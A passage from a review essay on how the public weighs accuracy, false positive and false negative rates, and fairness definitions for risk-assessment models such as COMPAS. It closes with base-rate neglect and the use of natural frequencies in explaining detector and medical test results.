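For Model B, accuracy is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 70%. When the two error rates are equal, as they are for Model A, accuracy is one minus that rate, whatever the base rate. Across Black and white defendants combined, COMPAS's two error rates are also about equal, although it errs in opposite directions for the two groups. By ProPublica's counts, both overall rates are about 35% and accuracy is about 65%. Someone who already knows this accuracy learns from the overall error rates only that COMPAS is about as likely to misjudge a reoffender as a non-reoffender, whereas Model B's error rates show that it misses most reoffenders.

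Showing error rates should greatly change opinions of models whose false positive and false negative rates differ widely, and barely change opinions of models whose two rates are similar. If people think worse of a model with similar rates after seeing them, the likely reason is the wording, because "wrong about 35%" draws more attention to failures than "right about 65%" does.

The cleanest test would describe Models A and B to one group by accuracy alone and to another by accuracy and error rates, then ask everyone which model they trust more. The first group would have no reason to prefer either. In the second, people who worry most about wrongful detention should trust B more, and people who worry most about crime should trust A more. Average trust might be the same in both groups, even if everyone in the second had formed a preference. The closest existing experiments each cover part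 of this comparison.

### Trading one error against the other

Yu and colleagues built an interface for their family of recidivism models. Users could move a slider to change the cut-off above which the model flagged a defendant, and see wrong flags fall as misses rose. A second control let them trade total errors against the gap between groups. The interface showed numbers of people instead of rates because the researchers thought numbers were easier to explain.

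The researchers recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk in August 2019 and analysed the answers of 286 people. Of these, 93 saw the confusion matrix as four fields of dots, with one dot for each defendant, and 86 read the same counts in sentences. The remaining 107 answered the questions without seeing either version. Everyone rated their trust in the algorithm's predictions at the start and end.

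Of the people who used an interface, 47.4% changed their trust rating. About 40 of them trusted the algorithm more afterwards and about 45 trusted it less, a difference that could easily be chance. Among those who saw no interface, 30% also changed their rating, either because the questions about trade-offs had made them think or because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. The interface therefore accounts for only about 17 percentage points of the 47.4%.

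We would expect this if people with different priorities were responding to the mix of errors, but participants' comments suggest other reasons too. One participant gained trust because "an accuracy of around 70% is fairly good", while another lost trust because of the "large error rate". Both were reacting to how often the algorithm was wrong overall, and may have started with different expectations. Expectations also seemed to decide whether a stated accuracy mattered in Bhattacharya and colleagues' experiment with language models. A third participant lost trust on learning that researchers could adjust the settings to produce almost any result they wanted. A printed pair of error rates would probably not have had that effect, because readers can't tell from the rates that somebody chose the cut-off.

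People with an interface saw the model's accuracy, its errors and the gap between groups, and could change that gap, while people without one had none of this. The experiment shows that exploring a model's errors unsettles people's trust in it, but because these differences were introduced together, it does not show how much of the effect came from seeing the two kinds of error separately.

The interfaces helped people understand the trade-offs. On the two questions about them, people without an interface got 37% right, compared with 56% for those who saw the dots and 66% for those who read the sentences, though the difference between dots and sentences was not statistically significant. People's ratings of their own understanding hardly differed, at 5.3 out of 7 without an interface and about 5.5 with one. Most people without an interface wrongly thought they understood the trade-offs, so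 designers can't rely on users to ask for error rates when they need them.

Yu and colleagues also interviewed six people with long experience of criminal justice, who answered all the comprehension questions correctly. One expected stakeholders to already have a weighting in mind, such as a false positive being three times as bad as a false negative. Another pointed out that the interface can make a trade-off clear but can't determine which balance is right.

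### Starting from accuracy

The classroom exercise with *Value Cards* comes closer to showing what happens when people see accuracy and error rates side by side. Shen and colleagues ran it over Zoom in September 2020 with 56 students in a course at Carnegie Mellon University. The eight models had accuracies from 43% to 71%, false positive rates from 1% to 87% and false negative rates from 3.4% to 94%.

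Many students first backed the most accurate model, although the cards also showed error rates. They changed their minds as they discussed the choice in teams. One wrote afterwards that the exercise had made them reconsider the idea that models can be "ranked" by accuracy. Before the exercise, students named an average of 2.3 measures as the most important to consider when designing a system, and 2.8 afterwards.

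Showing error rates next to accuracy may not do much by itself, if the students are any guide. Many of these computing students still looked at accuracy first, even though they had just had a lecture on the definitions. Having to defend a choice to other people seems to have changed their thinking. The evidence is thin, though, because no group saw accuracy alone and no group worked without the cards. The students were also in a class about the effects of AI on people, so they could guess what their teachers hoped they would learn.

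Some teams also received the role cards. The cards set each role's priorities, so the players' arguments are not evidence of what real defendants or communities want. The cards had no significant effect on which measures students later called important. Several students said the roles had made them more stubborn, and one admitted to fighting for their role without considering the others as much as they would have liked.

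The discussions show more about how people use error rates once they take them seriously. One team started from the presumption of innocence and gave the false positive rate special weight. A student on another team argued that for petty theft or shoplifting, a miss does society little harm. A third team could not agree on a model because it found no objective basis for treating one type of error as worse than the other. These are all arguments about values, which the students could have only because the cards separated the two types of error.

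*Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, 2019) reports a choice experiment on recidivism models in which accuracy also stood out, along with the size of the training data and the source of the algorithm. According to Yin and colleagues, people less often considered how transparent the model was or whether its training data were relevant. These priorities are odd, because the size of the training data adds little once someone knows how accurate a model was on test cases, whereas the relevance of the data directly affects whether the model will be as accurate in use. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that the public cares little about several of the factors that worry scholars. The reported results cover overall accuracy rather than the two kinds of error, so they can't show how much weight people would give a false positive rate. They do suggest that it would have to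 compete for attention with figures that sound impressive.

### How people weigh the two errors

People use error rates when they have only those to go on. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) asked about 9,000 people, recruited to resemble the US population, to choose between pairs of invented judges, bank managers or algorithms. Some respondents chose who should decide which defendants to release before trial, and others chose who should decide on bank loans. For each decision-maker, respondents saw the percentage of defendants who committed a crime after a mistaken release (or of applicants who defaulted on a loan) and separate false positive rates for white and minority people. The researchers varied these figures at random to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

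The table gives the change in a decision-maker's chance of being chosen, in percentage points, when one of its figures rises by one point. The last row, the sum of the two rows above it, is the effect of raising the false positive rate for everybody.

| Rise of one point in | Pretrial release | Bank loans |
|---|---|---|
| Crime rate or default rate | −1.1 | −4.3 |
| False positive rate, white people | −0.6 | −2.6 |
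| False positive rate, minority people | −0.8 | −3.6 |
| False positive rate, everybody | −1.4 | −6.2 |

Bansak and Paulson compare the figures one at a time and correctly report that the crime or default rate mattered most. However, each false positive rate covers only some defendants or applicants, while the crime or default rate covers all of them. When wrongful detentions are measured across all defendants, people react somewhat more strongly to a one-point rise in them than to a one-point rise in crime, and the same is true of wrongly refused loans and defaults. The study therefore does not show that the public minds crime more than wrongful detention.

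The estimates also suggest roughly how people would judge Models A and B. Model A misses 120 reoffenders in 1,000 defendants, or 12%, and Model B misses 24%. By the estimates for pretrial release, B's extra misses would lower its chance of being chosen over a random rival by 13 points, and its lower false positive rate (10% against 30%) would raise that chance by 28, leaving it about 15 points above A's. If the designer instead reported misses as a share of reoffenders, the rates would be 30% and 60%. If people reacted in the same way to each percentage point, B's misses would then lower its chance by 33 points and A would come out five points ahead, although only the denominator had changed.

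This is an extrapolation, and people may notice what a percentage is a share of. They may also react differently when an accuracy figure appears beside the error rates, since Bansak and Paulson showed only the error rates. Their respondents had another advantage over most users of a risk tool, because before making any choices they read about the consequences of each kind of mistake, including that a false positive meant wrongly holding someone in jail or denying them a loan.

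On average, respondents preferred human decision-makers to algorithms with the same performance figures, though their preferences varied a good deal. They wanted similar performance from both.

*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) reports a German survey that asked directly about each type of error. A representative sample of 3,086 people estimated how many mistakes algorithms or human experts make, then gave the largest number they would accept. The questions used groups of 100. For example, respondents imagined 100 insolvent people and estimated how many the credit agency would wrongly rate as solvent.

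For recidivism, survey respondents found false negatives slightly less acceptable than false positives. The difference was statistically significant, but the type of error explained less than 1% of the variation in the answers. The gap between the errors people expected and the errors they would accept was far larger. For recidivism, they would accept 18 fewer false positives and 21 fewer false negatives per 100 people than they expected. Across the survey's four subjects, respondents thought that about one algorithmic decision in four was wrong.

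People with such standards would probably dislike COMPAS if they saw its error rates, whichever kind of error they minded more. Rebitschek and colleagues also classed 61% of the respondents as overestimating its performance and 25% as underestimating it. On average, the respondents' estimates implied that an algorithm would rank a reoffender above a non-reoffender 75% of the time, compared with a published figure of 68% for COMPAS. The respondents never saw the real figures, so the survey doesn't show whether seeing them would have lowered trust. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, where people did see a model's errors, about as many gained trust as lost it.

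The survey also suggests that which errors people mind depends on what the algorithm is used for and on their own circumstances. For algorithms that judge whether someone lives healthily, people were more willing to accept an unhealthy person being judged healthy than a healthy person being judged unhealthy. Respondents who had been unemployed in the past ten years were more willing than others to accept hiring algorithms that pass unsuitable applicants, which makes sense because that error gets someone a job.

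Yin and colleagues describe a related 2015 survey by Kay and colleagues, which asked people whether the performance of classifiers in four hypothetical applications, including electricity monitoring and location tracking, was acceptable. People gave more weight to the hit rate than to the predictive value, meaning they would accept some false alarms to avoid misses. The size of this difference varied with the application.

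Judged in this way, Model A would easily beat Model B, because A's hit rate is 30 points higher (70% against 40%), while B's predictive value is only about 12 points higher (73% against 61%). People would prefer B only if they valued a point of predictive value about two and a half times as much as a point of hit rate. But neither measure counts the people whom a model correctly leaves alone. This omission matters little for an electricity monitor, which does no harm when it correctly detects nothing, but it matters a great deal in court, where Model B correctly clears 120 more people than Model A. A preference measured on household gadgets is therefore a poor guide to which recidivism model people would choose.

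Yu and colleagues also asked participants to pick the recidivism model that best matched their values. The most popular choice, at 29.4%, was the model in the middle, which made the fewest total errors. They report that, among the other participants, more chose models that reduced false negatives than models that reduced false positives. But they explain this as a preference for releasing people who might reoffend over holding people who would not, which would instead favour models that reduce false positives. Participants clearly differed in their choices, but it is unclear which way the majority leaned.

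These studies give designers little reason to prioritise one type of error for all users. Kay and colleagues' respondents disliked misses more, the German respondents disliked them very slightly more, and Bansak and Paulson's respondents reacted a little more strongly to wrongful detention. The methods differ too much for these results to simply offset each other. For example, people can state how many errors they would tolerate without making a trade-off, whereas choosing between two decision-makers usually means accepting more of one error to get less of the other.

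*Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care*, a British trial registered for the summer of 2025, is designed to force such choices. It describes an AI system by how many fewer at-risk children have their cases wrongly closed and how many fewer safe children have their cases wrongly taken further. Both errors are therefore given as numbers of children rather than as percentages with different denominators. The trial is meant to measure how much of either improvement people would give up for safeguards such as transparency about how the system reached a decision.

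### What error rates should do to reliance

Yu and colleagues measured trust and understanding, and Bansak and Paulson measured choices between decision-makers. Neither study recorded whether people followed a model's predictions differently after learning its error rates. People have good reason to do so, even when the accuracy stays the same.

A caseworker who has estimated a defendant's odds of reoffending before seeing the model's prediction can use the model's error rates to update them. If the model flags the defendant, she should multiply her odds by the hit rate divided by the false positive rate, which is 70 ÷ 30, or about 2.3, for Model A and 40 ÷ 10, or 4, for Model B. If it doesn't, she should multiply her odds by the false negative rate divided by the share of non-reoffenders the model clears, which is 30 ÷ 70, or about 0.43, for Model A and 60 ÷ 90, or about 0.67, for Model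 B. This assumes that, among people with the same outcome, her mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

| Her own estimate that he will reoffend | Model's prediction | Her estimate after Model A | Her estimate after Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Flagged | 44% | 57% |
| 65% | Not flagged | 44% | 55% |

If she predicts whichever outcome is more likely, she should change her mind about the first defendant when Model B flags them, but not when Model A does. She should change her mind about the second defendant when Model A gives the all-clear, but not when Model B does. Model B rarely flags anyone who won't reoffend, so its flags deserve more weight, but it misses so many reoffenders that its all-clears deserve less.

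An experiment that counted only how often people switched to a model's answer could easily miss the effect of showing error rates. People who saw them might follow the model's flags more and its all-clears less, and the two changes could cancel out in the overall switch fraction. Researchers would have to count switches to flags and switches to all-clears separately.

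## Which equality between groups people call fair

ProPublica condemned COMPAS because its false positive rates differed by race, and Northpointe defended it because its flags were correct about equally often for both races. Long and Hellman disagree about whether unequal error rates are a sign of unfairness. Several teams of researchers have asked the public which equality is fair. When people have to choose between equal false positive rates and equal accuracy, more of them choose equal false positive rates. Experiments that asked the question differently found other preferences, and no type of equality was the most popular in all of them.

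### Equal false positive rates against equal accuracy

In the best-known test, Harrison and colleagues told 502 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk that a city might use a model to make bail decisions about people charged with non-violent offences. The model would predict whether each defendant would turn up for trial, and the city would deny bail to those the model predicted would not.

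Each participant compared two models. One treated white and African American defendants equally on one property and unequally on another, and the other model did the reverse. The researchers drew the two properties at random from four:

| Property | Unequal version | Equal version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% for one group, 53% for the other | 61% for both |
| Share of defendants granted bail | 65% and 41% | 53% for both |
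| False positive rate | 45% and 24% | 35% for both |
| Use of race | the model uses race | the model does not use race |

The four properties make six pairs. For each pair, half the participants saw worse figures for white defendants and half saw worse figures for African American defendants, which made 12 versions with about 40 people each.

Participants read about defendants "mistakenly denied bail", meaning people who would have come to their trial although the model predicted they would not. Bar charts showed the percentages for each group. The researchers avoided the term "false positive" because they thought people might misunderstand what a "positive" was.

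These are the answers of the people who chose between equal false positive rates and equal accuracy:

| Group with the worse figures | Prefer equal false positive rates | Prefer equal accuracy | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 53.7% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| African American defendants | 56.8% | 18.2% | 25.0% |

More than three-quarters of people with a preference favored equal false positive rates. They were only a small majority of everyone asked, because at least a quarter could not decide.

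Other differences between the two models weaken this result as evidence about equality. The model with equal false positive rates was 79% accurate for one group and 53% for the other. If the groups were the same size, its overall accuracy was 66%, compared with 61% for the other model, and both had an average false positive rate of about 35%. Someone who cared only about avoiding mistakes would therefore have picked the same model as someone who cared about equality. The wording may also have favored that model, because "mistakenly denied bail" brings to mind a wrongly jailed person and "accuracy" does not.

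Harrison and colleagues based the 61%, the 45% and 24%, and the 65% and 41% on the COMPAS data, but had to invent the rates for models that do not exist, such as one with a false positive rate of 35% for both groups.

A single model can have both equal accuracy and equal false positive rates across groups. For example, a model that misjudged 35% of the defendants who would come to trial and 35% of those who would not, in both groups, would have equal false positive rates and be 65% accurate for both. The proof in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* does not rule this out, because it concerns predictive value, not accuracy. Harrison and colleagues therefore asked people to choose between two compatible equalities, and did not test equal predictive value, which Northpointe had defended.

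Only one of the other ten versions produced a clear preference. In that version, white defendants had the worse figures, and 47.4% of people preferred equal false positive rates to equal shares granted bail, while 15.8% preferred the reverse. The preference disappeared when African American defendants had the worse figures. In each of the nine versions without a clear preference, at least 24.4% of people favoured each option.

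It is unclear how much the race of the disadvantaged group mattered. The differences between the paired versions were sometimes large but never statistically significant, and with about 40 people in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Only ten of the 502 participants mentioned the disadvantaged group when explaining their choice. Harrison and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Saxena and colleagues on dividing loan money between two people. Participants in that experiment thought it fairer to give everything to the person with the better repayment record than to split the money, but only when that person was Black.

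### Unbiased but not fair

Harrison and colleagues also asked people to rate each model's bias and fairness separately, and the two ratings differed. Participants leaned towards calling 16 of the 24 models unbiased, counting each version separately, but they leaned towards calling only one fair, and they leaned towards calling six unfair. People almost never called a model fair if they thought it biased, but 39% of participants rated at least one model as at most somewhat biased and also at most somewhat fair.

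One participant, comparing equal false positive rates with equal shares granted bail, thought the model that mistakenly denied bail to 35% of both groups was unbiased because it treated them alike. But the participant wrote that 35% "still seems like a high error rate" and called the model only "somewhat fair".

Bias, on this understanding, is a difference between groups, while fairness also depends on how badly the model treats everyone. If a model recommended jail for 90% of the people in each group who should have gone free, its false positive rates would be equal. Someone who learns only that a model's error rates are equal may therefore agree that it is unbiased but still want to know how high the rates are before calling it fair.

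Bansak and Paulson asked Americans to choose between invented judges, bank managers and algorithms, and found that the level of errors mattered much more to them than the gap between groups. In the pretrial scenario, respondents valued closing a 20-point gap between white and minority false positive rates about as much as cutting both rates by three points. They had read that such gaps raise concerns about discrimination, but had to work out the size of the gap themselves.

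Their estimates roughly indicate how little equality alone might matter in the bail scenario. Replacing false positive rates of 45% and 24% with 35% for both groups would raise a decision-maker's chance of being chosen by about six percentage points if minority defendants had faced the 45% rate, and by about one point if white defendants had. The average rate barely changes, so equality is nearly the only improvement. Harrison and colleagues' participants favoured equal rates by almost 40 points, but they had only two properties to judge by, and the charts made the equality obvious.

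### Equal shares of positive predictions

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, found instead that most of their participants' choices fitted demographic parity, the rule that a model should flag the same share of each group, whether or not the flags are right. This contradicted the researchers' prediction that most people would favour equal false positive or false negative rates for recidivism and equal accuracy for medical predictions.

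In one study, 100 Mechanical Turk workers saw two algorithms' predictions of whether ten pictured people would reoffend, along with what each person actually did. Colours marked each person's race and sex. Participants said which algorithm was more discriminatory and why, rather than choosing a definition of fairness, then did the same for up to 19 more pairs of algorithms. Another 100 people did the task with skin cancer predictions. The two algorithms in a pair always had the same overall accuracy.

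Software inferred each participant's definition of fairness from their answers. It first assigned equal probability to four definitions. After each answer, it raised the probability of the definitions under which the chosen algorithm was more unequal, then picked the next pair of algorithms to best distinguish the remaining definitions. In simulations, about 20 pairs picked this way were enough to identify a participant's definition, while random pairs took at least 600. The researchers matched a participant to a definition if its final probability was above 80%.

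| What should be equal across groups | Recidivism | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people flagged | 80% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 2% | 0% |
| False negative rate | 4% | 0% |
| No clear match | 14% | 24% |

False positive rates were not among the options. The researchers added them in a smaller follow-up with 50 people for each scenario, and removed the option of flagging an equal share of each group. For recidivism, 32% of participants made choices that matched equal false positive rates, 18% matched equal false negative rates and half matched none of the measures. For skin cancer, 28% matched equal accuracy, 18% matched equal false positive rates and 52% matched none.

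Northpointe defended the definition under which flags are right equally often in both groups, which means the share of flags that are wrong is also equal. No more than 2% of participants made choices that matched this definition in any of the four tests. The method may have put the definition at a disadvantage, but this is the only one of these experiments that let participants favour it.

Harrison and colleagues think the display explains why the two studies disagree. Participants could compare the share of each group flagged just by counting flags, but to compare false positive rates they had to find the people in each group who did not reoffend, count how many of them the algorithm had flagged, and divide. The groups were also very small, because only ten people were split by race and sex. If only one person in a group did not reoffend, the group's false positive rate can only be 0% or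 100%.

Srivastava and colleagues had partly tested this explanation by giving 20 people in each scenario a menu that showed the inequalities already calculated. Flagging an equal share of each group still matched the answers of 17 people for recidivism, but only nine for skin cancer. So the effort of counting may explain some of the result for cancer, but it seems to explain little of it for recidivism.

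The question also differed, as Srivastava and colleagues asked which algorithm was more discriminatory, while Harrison and colleagues asked which model people would choose. A participant might first notice that an algorithm flags one group more often and call that discriminatory, but refuse to fix it if doing so meant more wrongful detention for one group. Srivastava and colleagues' pairs of algorithms did not necessarily require participants to consider that trade-off.

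Requiring a tool to flag the same share of each group can force it to make many wrong predictions. Take two groups of 1,000 people in which 500 and 300 will reoffend. A perfect tool would flag 500 and 300, and so would fail this test of fairness. To flag 400 in each group, it would have to miss 100 people who will reoffend and flag 100 who will not. One of Srivastava and colleagues' participants raised this difficulty by asking whether it is "discriminatory to predict correctly".

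The preferred kind of equality also varies by country. Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024), in *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders*, surveyed 1,000 people each in China, France, Japan and the United States. Respondents read about hiring, an art prize and an employee award, and chose one of four kinds of equality for each. Japanese and American respondents most often wanted qualified people in each group to have the same chance of selection. French respondents most often wanted the same number of people selected from each group. Chinese respondents most often wanted chances to be equal across groups among qualified people and also among unqualified people.

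The rule Americans favoured is close to what Harrison and colleagues found. A qualified applicant who is rejected is like a harmless defendant who is denied bail, and both rules require that deserving people in each group face the same risk of being turned down. But Sasaki and colleagues analysed only people who answered at least four of eight comprehension questions correctly, which left 1,533 of the 4,000, including 284 Americans. They also suggest that the French may have chosen equal numbers because that rule was the easiest to understand.

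### When people know how the groups differ

Harrison's and Srivastava's participants learned how a model treated each group but not why the groups differed. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, gave people some of this background and found that it changed what they thought fair. Their 85 participants rated systems that predict cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B" from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair).

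One question, for example, described a model trained only on Race A that was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B that was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three systems trained on both groups:

| System | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Both groups at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Each group at its own level | 88% | 78% |

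Participants gave higher ratings to systems with equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate. When they knew nothing about separate models, they rated equal accuracy at the higher level as the fairest. When the separate models' accuracy differed by ten points, the system that kept the gap got the highest average rating. Its rating was clearly higher than that of the system that set both groups at the average accuracy, but its lead over the system that set both at the higher level was not statistically significant in most comparisons.

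This last preference is odd, because a system that is 88% accurate for both races is better for Race B than one that is 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B, and it is no worse for Race A. Participants may have doubted that the equal system was achievable, or suspected that someone had tampered with the results to get it. Tong and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the separate models' figures and judged everything else against them.

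Participants also considered where the gap came from. In some questions, Race A had three or 20 times as much training data as Race B. If accuracy was also higher for Race A, the data could explain the gap, and participants showed no clear preference among the three systems. If accuracy was lower for Race A despite the extra data, the task seemed harder for that group, and participants mostly rated the system that kept the gap as fairest.

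Their reasoning partly resembles Long's argument that unequal error rates need not be unfair if they result from a real difference between groups. But the study varied accuracy and did not mention false positive rates, so participants could not tell whether a system that was 78% accurate for Race B missed many cancers or raised many false alarms. They might have been less forgiving of a gap if they had known it consisted of missed cancers.

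The participants were also not typical members of the public. Tong and colleagues recruited people with some knowledge of machine learning through university mailing lists and data-science groups on LinkedIn. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 did not finish it, and the researchers excluded more than 100 others for inconsistent, hasty or uniform answers.

If the finding carries over to COMPAS, people's opinions of its false positive rates would depend on the explanation given with them. Readers might accept the gap if they believe it follows from Black defendants in Broward County reoffending more often, but they would have a reason to reject it if they believe that police arrested Black defendants more readily for the same conduct.

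### What people will give up for equality

People's support for equality also depends on how much accuracy is lost to achieve it. In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025), 1,975 Americans chose between two algorithms for lending, insurance or healthcare. One was 70%, 80% or 90% accurate but made more mistakes about women, people of colour or people with disabilities. The other had a smaller gap between groups but was 5, 10 or 20 percentage points less accurate overall.

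Participants chose the more equal algorithm in 53.5% of cases. Support for it fell sharply as the loss of accuracy grew, and rose when the other algorithm put the group at a greater disadvantage. Democrats leaned towards equality and Republicans towards accuracy. The description of the disadvantage was ambiguous. For example, participants read that the algorithm was 20% more likely to misclassify women than men. If it misclassified 10% of men, that could mean it misclassified either 12% or 30% of women.

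*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) found much less support for equality. For a system that would help to set prison sentences, 80% of participants chose accuracy over equal treatment, including 45% who accepted strong bias. When equality put the privacy of people in the training data at risk, 63% chose equality. The accuracy question may have made bias seem harmless. In the example Bosri and colleagues give, the system favoured brunettes, a group with no history of discrimination comparable to that of Black defendants. Participants also had to accept "highly incorrect" results to remove the bias completely.

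Srivastava and colleagues offered a similar choice, with accuracy broken down by sex:

| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Middle | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Equal | 86% | 86% | 86% |

More people chose the most accurate algorithm when mistakes were serious, as with skin cancer or prison sentences, than when they were less serious, as with flu or bail amounts. The equal algorithm is worse for both women and men, so people who rejected it may have objected to that loss rather than to equality itself. Asking people to choose between equality and women's interests would require a different table.

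### The preference for a human judge

Many people would rather have a human judge than a model. After comparing two models, participants in Harrison and colleagues' study said whether they would prefer a human judge to the model they liked better. In the comparison of false positive rates with accuracy, 65.9% preferred the judge when African American defendants had the worse figures, and 80.5% did when white defendants had them. Participants significantly preferred the judge in eight of the 12 versions and the model in none.

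Many participants preferred a judge even when they considered the models fair. In one version, the model did not use race but granted bail to more African American than white defendants. In that version, 80.6% of participants called the model mostly or completely fair, but only 44.4% preferred a model to a judge. Even among people who thought neither of their models was biased, about half preferred the judge.

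In about three quarters of their explanations, people who wanted a judge said that a judge can consider each case on its own. Others said that judges are more accountable or capable of moral reasoning. One participant expected a judge to "see past the race of the offender". People who preferred the model often assumed the opposite, that judges are biased and models are objective.

The participants had figures for the model's mistakes but had to imagine the judge's. Bosri and colleagues found a similar preference in a survey that gave no performance figures for human or automated decisions. For prison sentencing, 45.7% found human decisions acceptable and 32.9% found automated ones acceptable. For hiring, the figures were 75.8% and 44.3%, but for medical insurance they were almost equal.

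Two experiments compared people and algorithms that performed equally well. Bansak and Paulson's respondents still preferred human decision-makers on average. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, also made every prediction identical for both. They showed 179 people ten loan applicants one at a time, with a prediction of whether each would repay, and then revealed whether the applicant had repaid. Some participants read that a credit analyst had made the predictions and others that a statistical model had.

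Everyone saw six correct predictions and four wrong ones. The four mistakes were all rejections of applicants who would have repaid. For some participants, two of the mistakes were about men and two about women. For the others, all four were about women, so the predictor rejected every woman who would have repaid and none of the men who would have. Both patterns have 60% accuracy, but their error rates by sex are very different.

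Participants rated the model as less accurate, less fair and harder to understand than the analyst, and were less willing to have a bank use it. The difference in fairness ratings was small to medium (Cohen's d = 0.33). Ratings of the model and the analyst were about the same before the first mistake. They diverged after it, but clearly only when all the mistakes were about women. Participants rated an analyst who made mistakes only about women roughly the same as a model whose mistakes were spread evenly.

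Their comments followed the same pattern. Among the comments the researchers could classify, 24% of those about the model mentioned unfairness, compared with 9% of those about the analyst. Two people who had watched the analyst reject every creditworthy woman wrote that the analyst was fair.

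## Can users act on a false positive rate?

Participants in Harrison and colleagues' study could say which false positive rates seemed fair without doing any arithmetic. A user of a predictive system has a harder task, because she must decide how likely a flag on a single case is to be right, and she can't work that out from the false positive rate alone.

### From the rate to the flag

Suppose a newsroom runs every picture it receives through software that detects AI-generated images. The vendor says the detector catches 90% of synthetic images and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. When a picture is flagged, an editor may well mistakenly conclude from the 1% figure that the flag is 99% likely to be right.

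Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, use these error rates to show why that is a mistake. They assume that 1% of the images are synthetic. Here is what happens to 10,000 images:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Real | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 189 flags are correct, so the predictive value is about 48%. The detector's accuracy is 98.9%, but a detector that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

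The flags are so often wrong because there are 99 times as many real images as synthetic ones, so the 1% of real images that are wrongly flagged outnumber the 90% of synthetic images that are caught. If the outcome is rare and the detector catches nearly every case, the editor can get a good estimate of how often flags are right by dividing the base rate by the sum of the base rate and the false positive rate. Here that is 1% ÷ (1% + 1%), or 50%. A false positive rate of 1% is therefore low if one image in ten is synthetic and high if one in 1,000 is.

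The same arithmetic applies to medical tests. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) gives the example of a man who has to take an HIV test to get a US residence permit. It assumes that 0.2% of applicants have the virus, and that the test detects 99% of infections and gives a false alarm for 2% of uninfected people. If the man tests positive, the chance that he is infected is about 9%.

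### Base-rate neglect

Psychologists call the editor's mistake base-rate neglect, which means judging how likely something is from the evidence about one case while ignoring how common it is. In a well-known problem, 1% of women who attend breast screening have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. A woman with a positive test therefore has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. According to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, a 1982 report found that 95 out of 100 physicians estimated this chance to be between 70% and 80%.

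Those physicians' answers were close to the hit rate, so they may have mistaken it for the predictive value. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how people rely on AI when one outcome is much rarer than the other, cites evidence that patients make the same mistake about strep throat and heart attacks.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also asked participants to write down their working, to study how people reach wrong answers. Of 433 answers to problems stated in percentages, 69 were right and reached by a valid method. In 99 others, people gave the hit rate or a figure within five percentage points of it. In 39, they multiplied the base rate by the hit rate, which ignores false alarms. In another 30, they subtracted the false positive rate from the hit rate. For the newsroom's detector, these three methods would give 90%, 0.9% and 89%, but the right answer is 48%.

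### Counts against percentages

The same problems are easier when they are stated in whole numbers of people. In a version of the breast cancer problem, 10 out of every 1,000 women have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem, the formula for the calculation. They counted an answer as correct only if both the number and the written working were right. Students answered 16% of the problems correctly when the figures were percentages and 46% when they were counts. When a shorter version of each problem gave only the two figures needed for the answer, the scores were 28% with percentages and 50% with counts.

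Counts help because they already contain the base rate. A user with percentages has to multiply each error rate by the size of its group before she can compare them, whereas a user with counts only has to add and divide. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also argue that people evolved to learn from counting events and not from percentages. Other psychologists think counts help mainly because they make it clear which group is part of which. If they are right, a good diagram of the groups should help too, even with percentages, and it does. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, report these pooled results from earlier experiments:

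| Share of people who answer correctly | Without a visual aid | With a visual aid |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 4% | 26% |
| Counts | 24% | 47% |

The pooled figures come from Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs's meta-analysis of 90 comparisons from 30 papers, which they summarise in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (2016). They found that counts had a smaller advantage when both versions came with a diagram or left out unnecessary figures.

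Counts help professionals too. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, 19.7% of answers were correct with percentages and 38.8% with counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that 46% of physicians got the right answer with counts. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a study of 160 gynaecologists, in which 21% correctly worked out what a positive mammogram meant before they learned to turn percentages into counts, and 87% did afterwards.

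Rewording a percentage is not enough, because people in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's second experiment did equally badly with "the probability is 80%" and "80% of women with breast cancer". Counts can also mislead if they come from separate tests of each group. Suppose the vendor tested the image detector on 100 synthetic and 100 real images, and it flagged 90 of the synthetic ones and one of the real ones. An editor who saw only those counts would conclude that 99% of flags are right (90 of 91), but that figure depends on the vendor's choice to test equal numbers of each kind.

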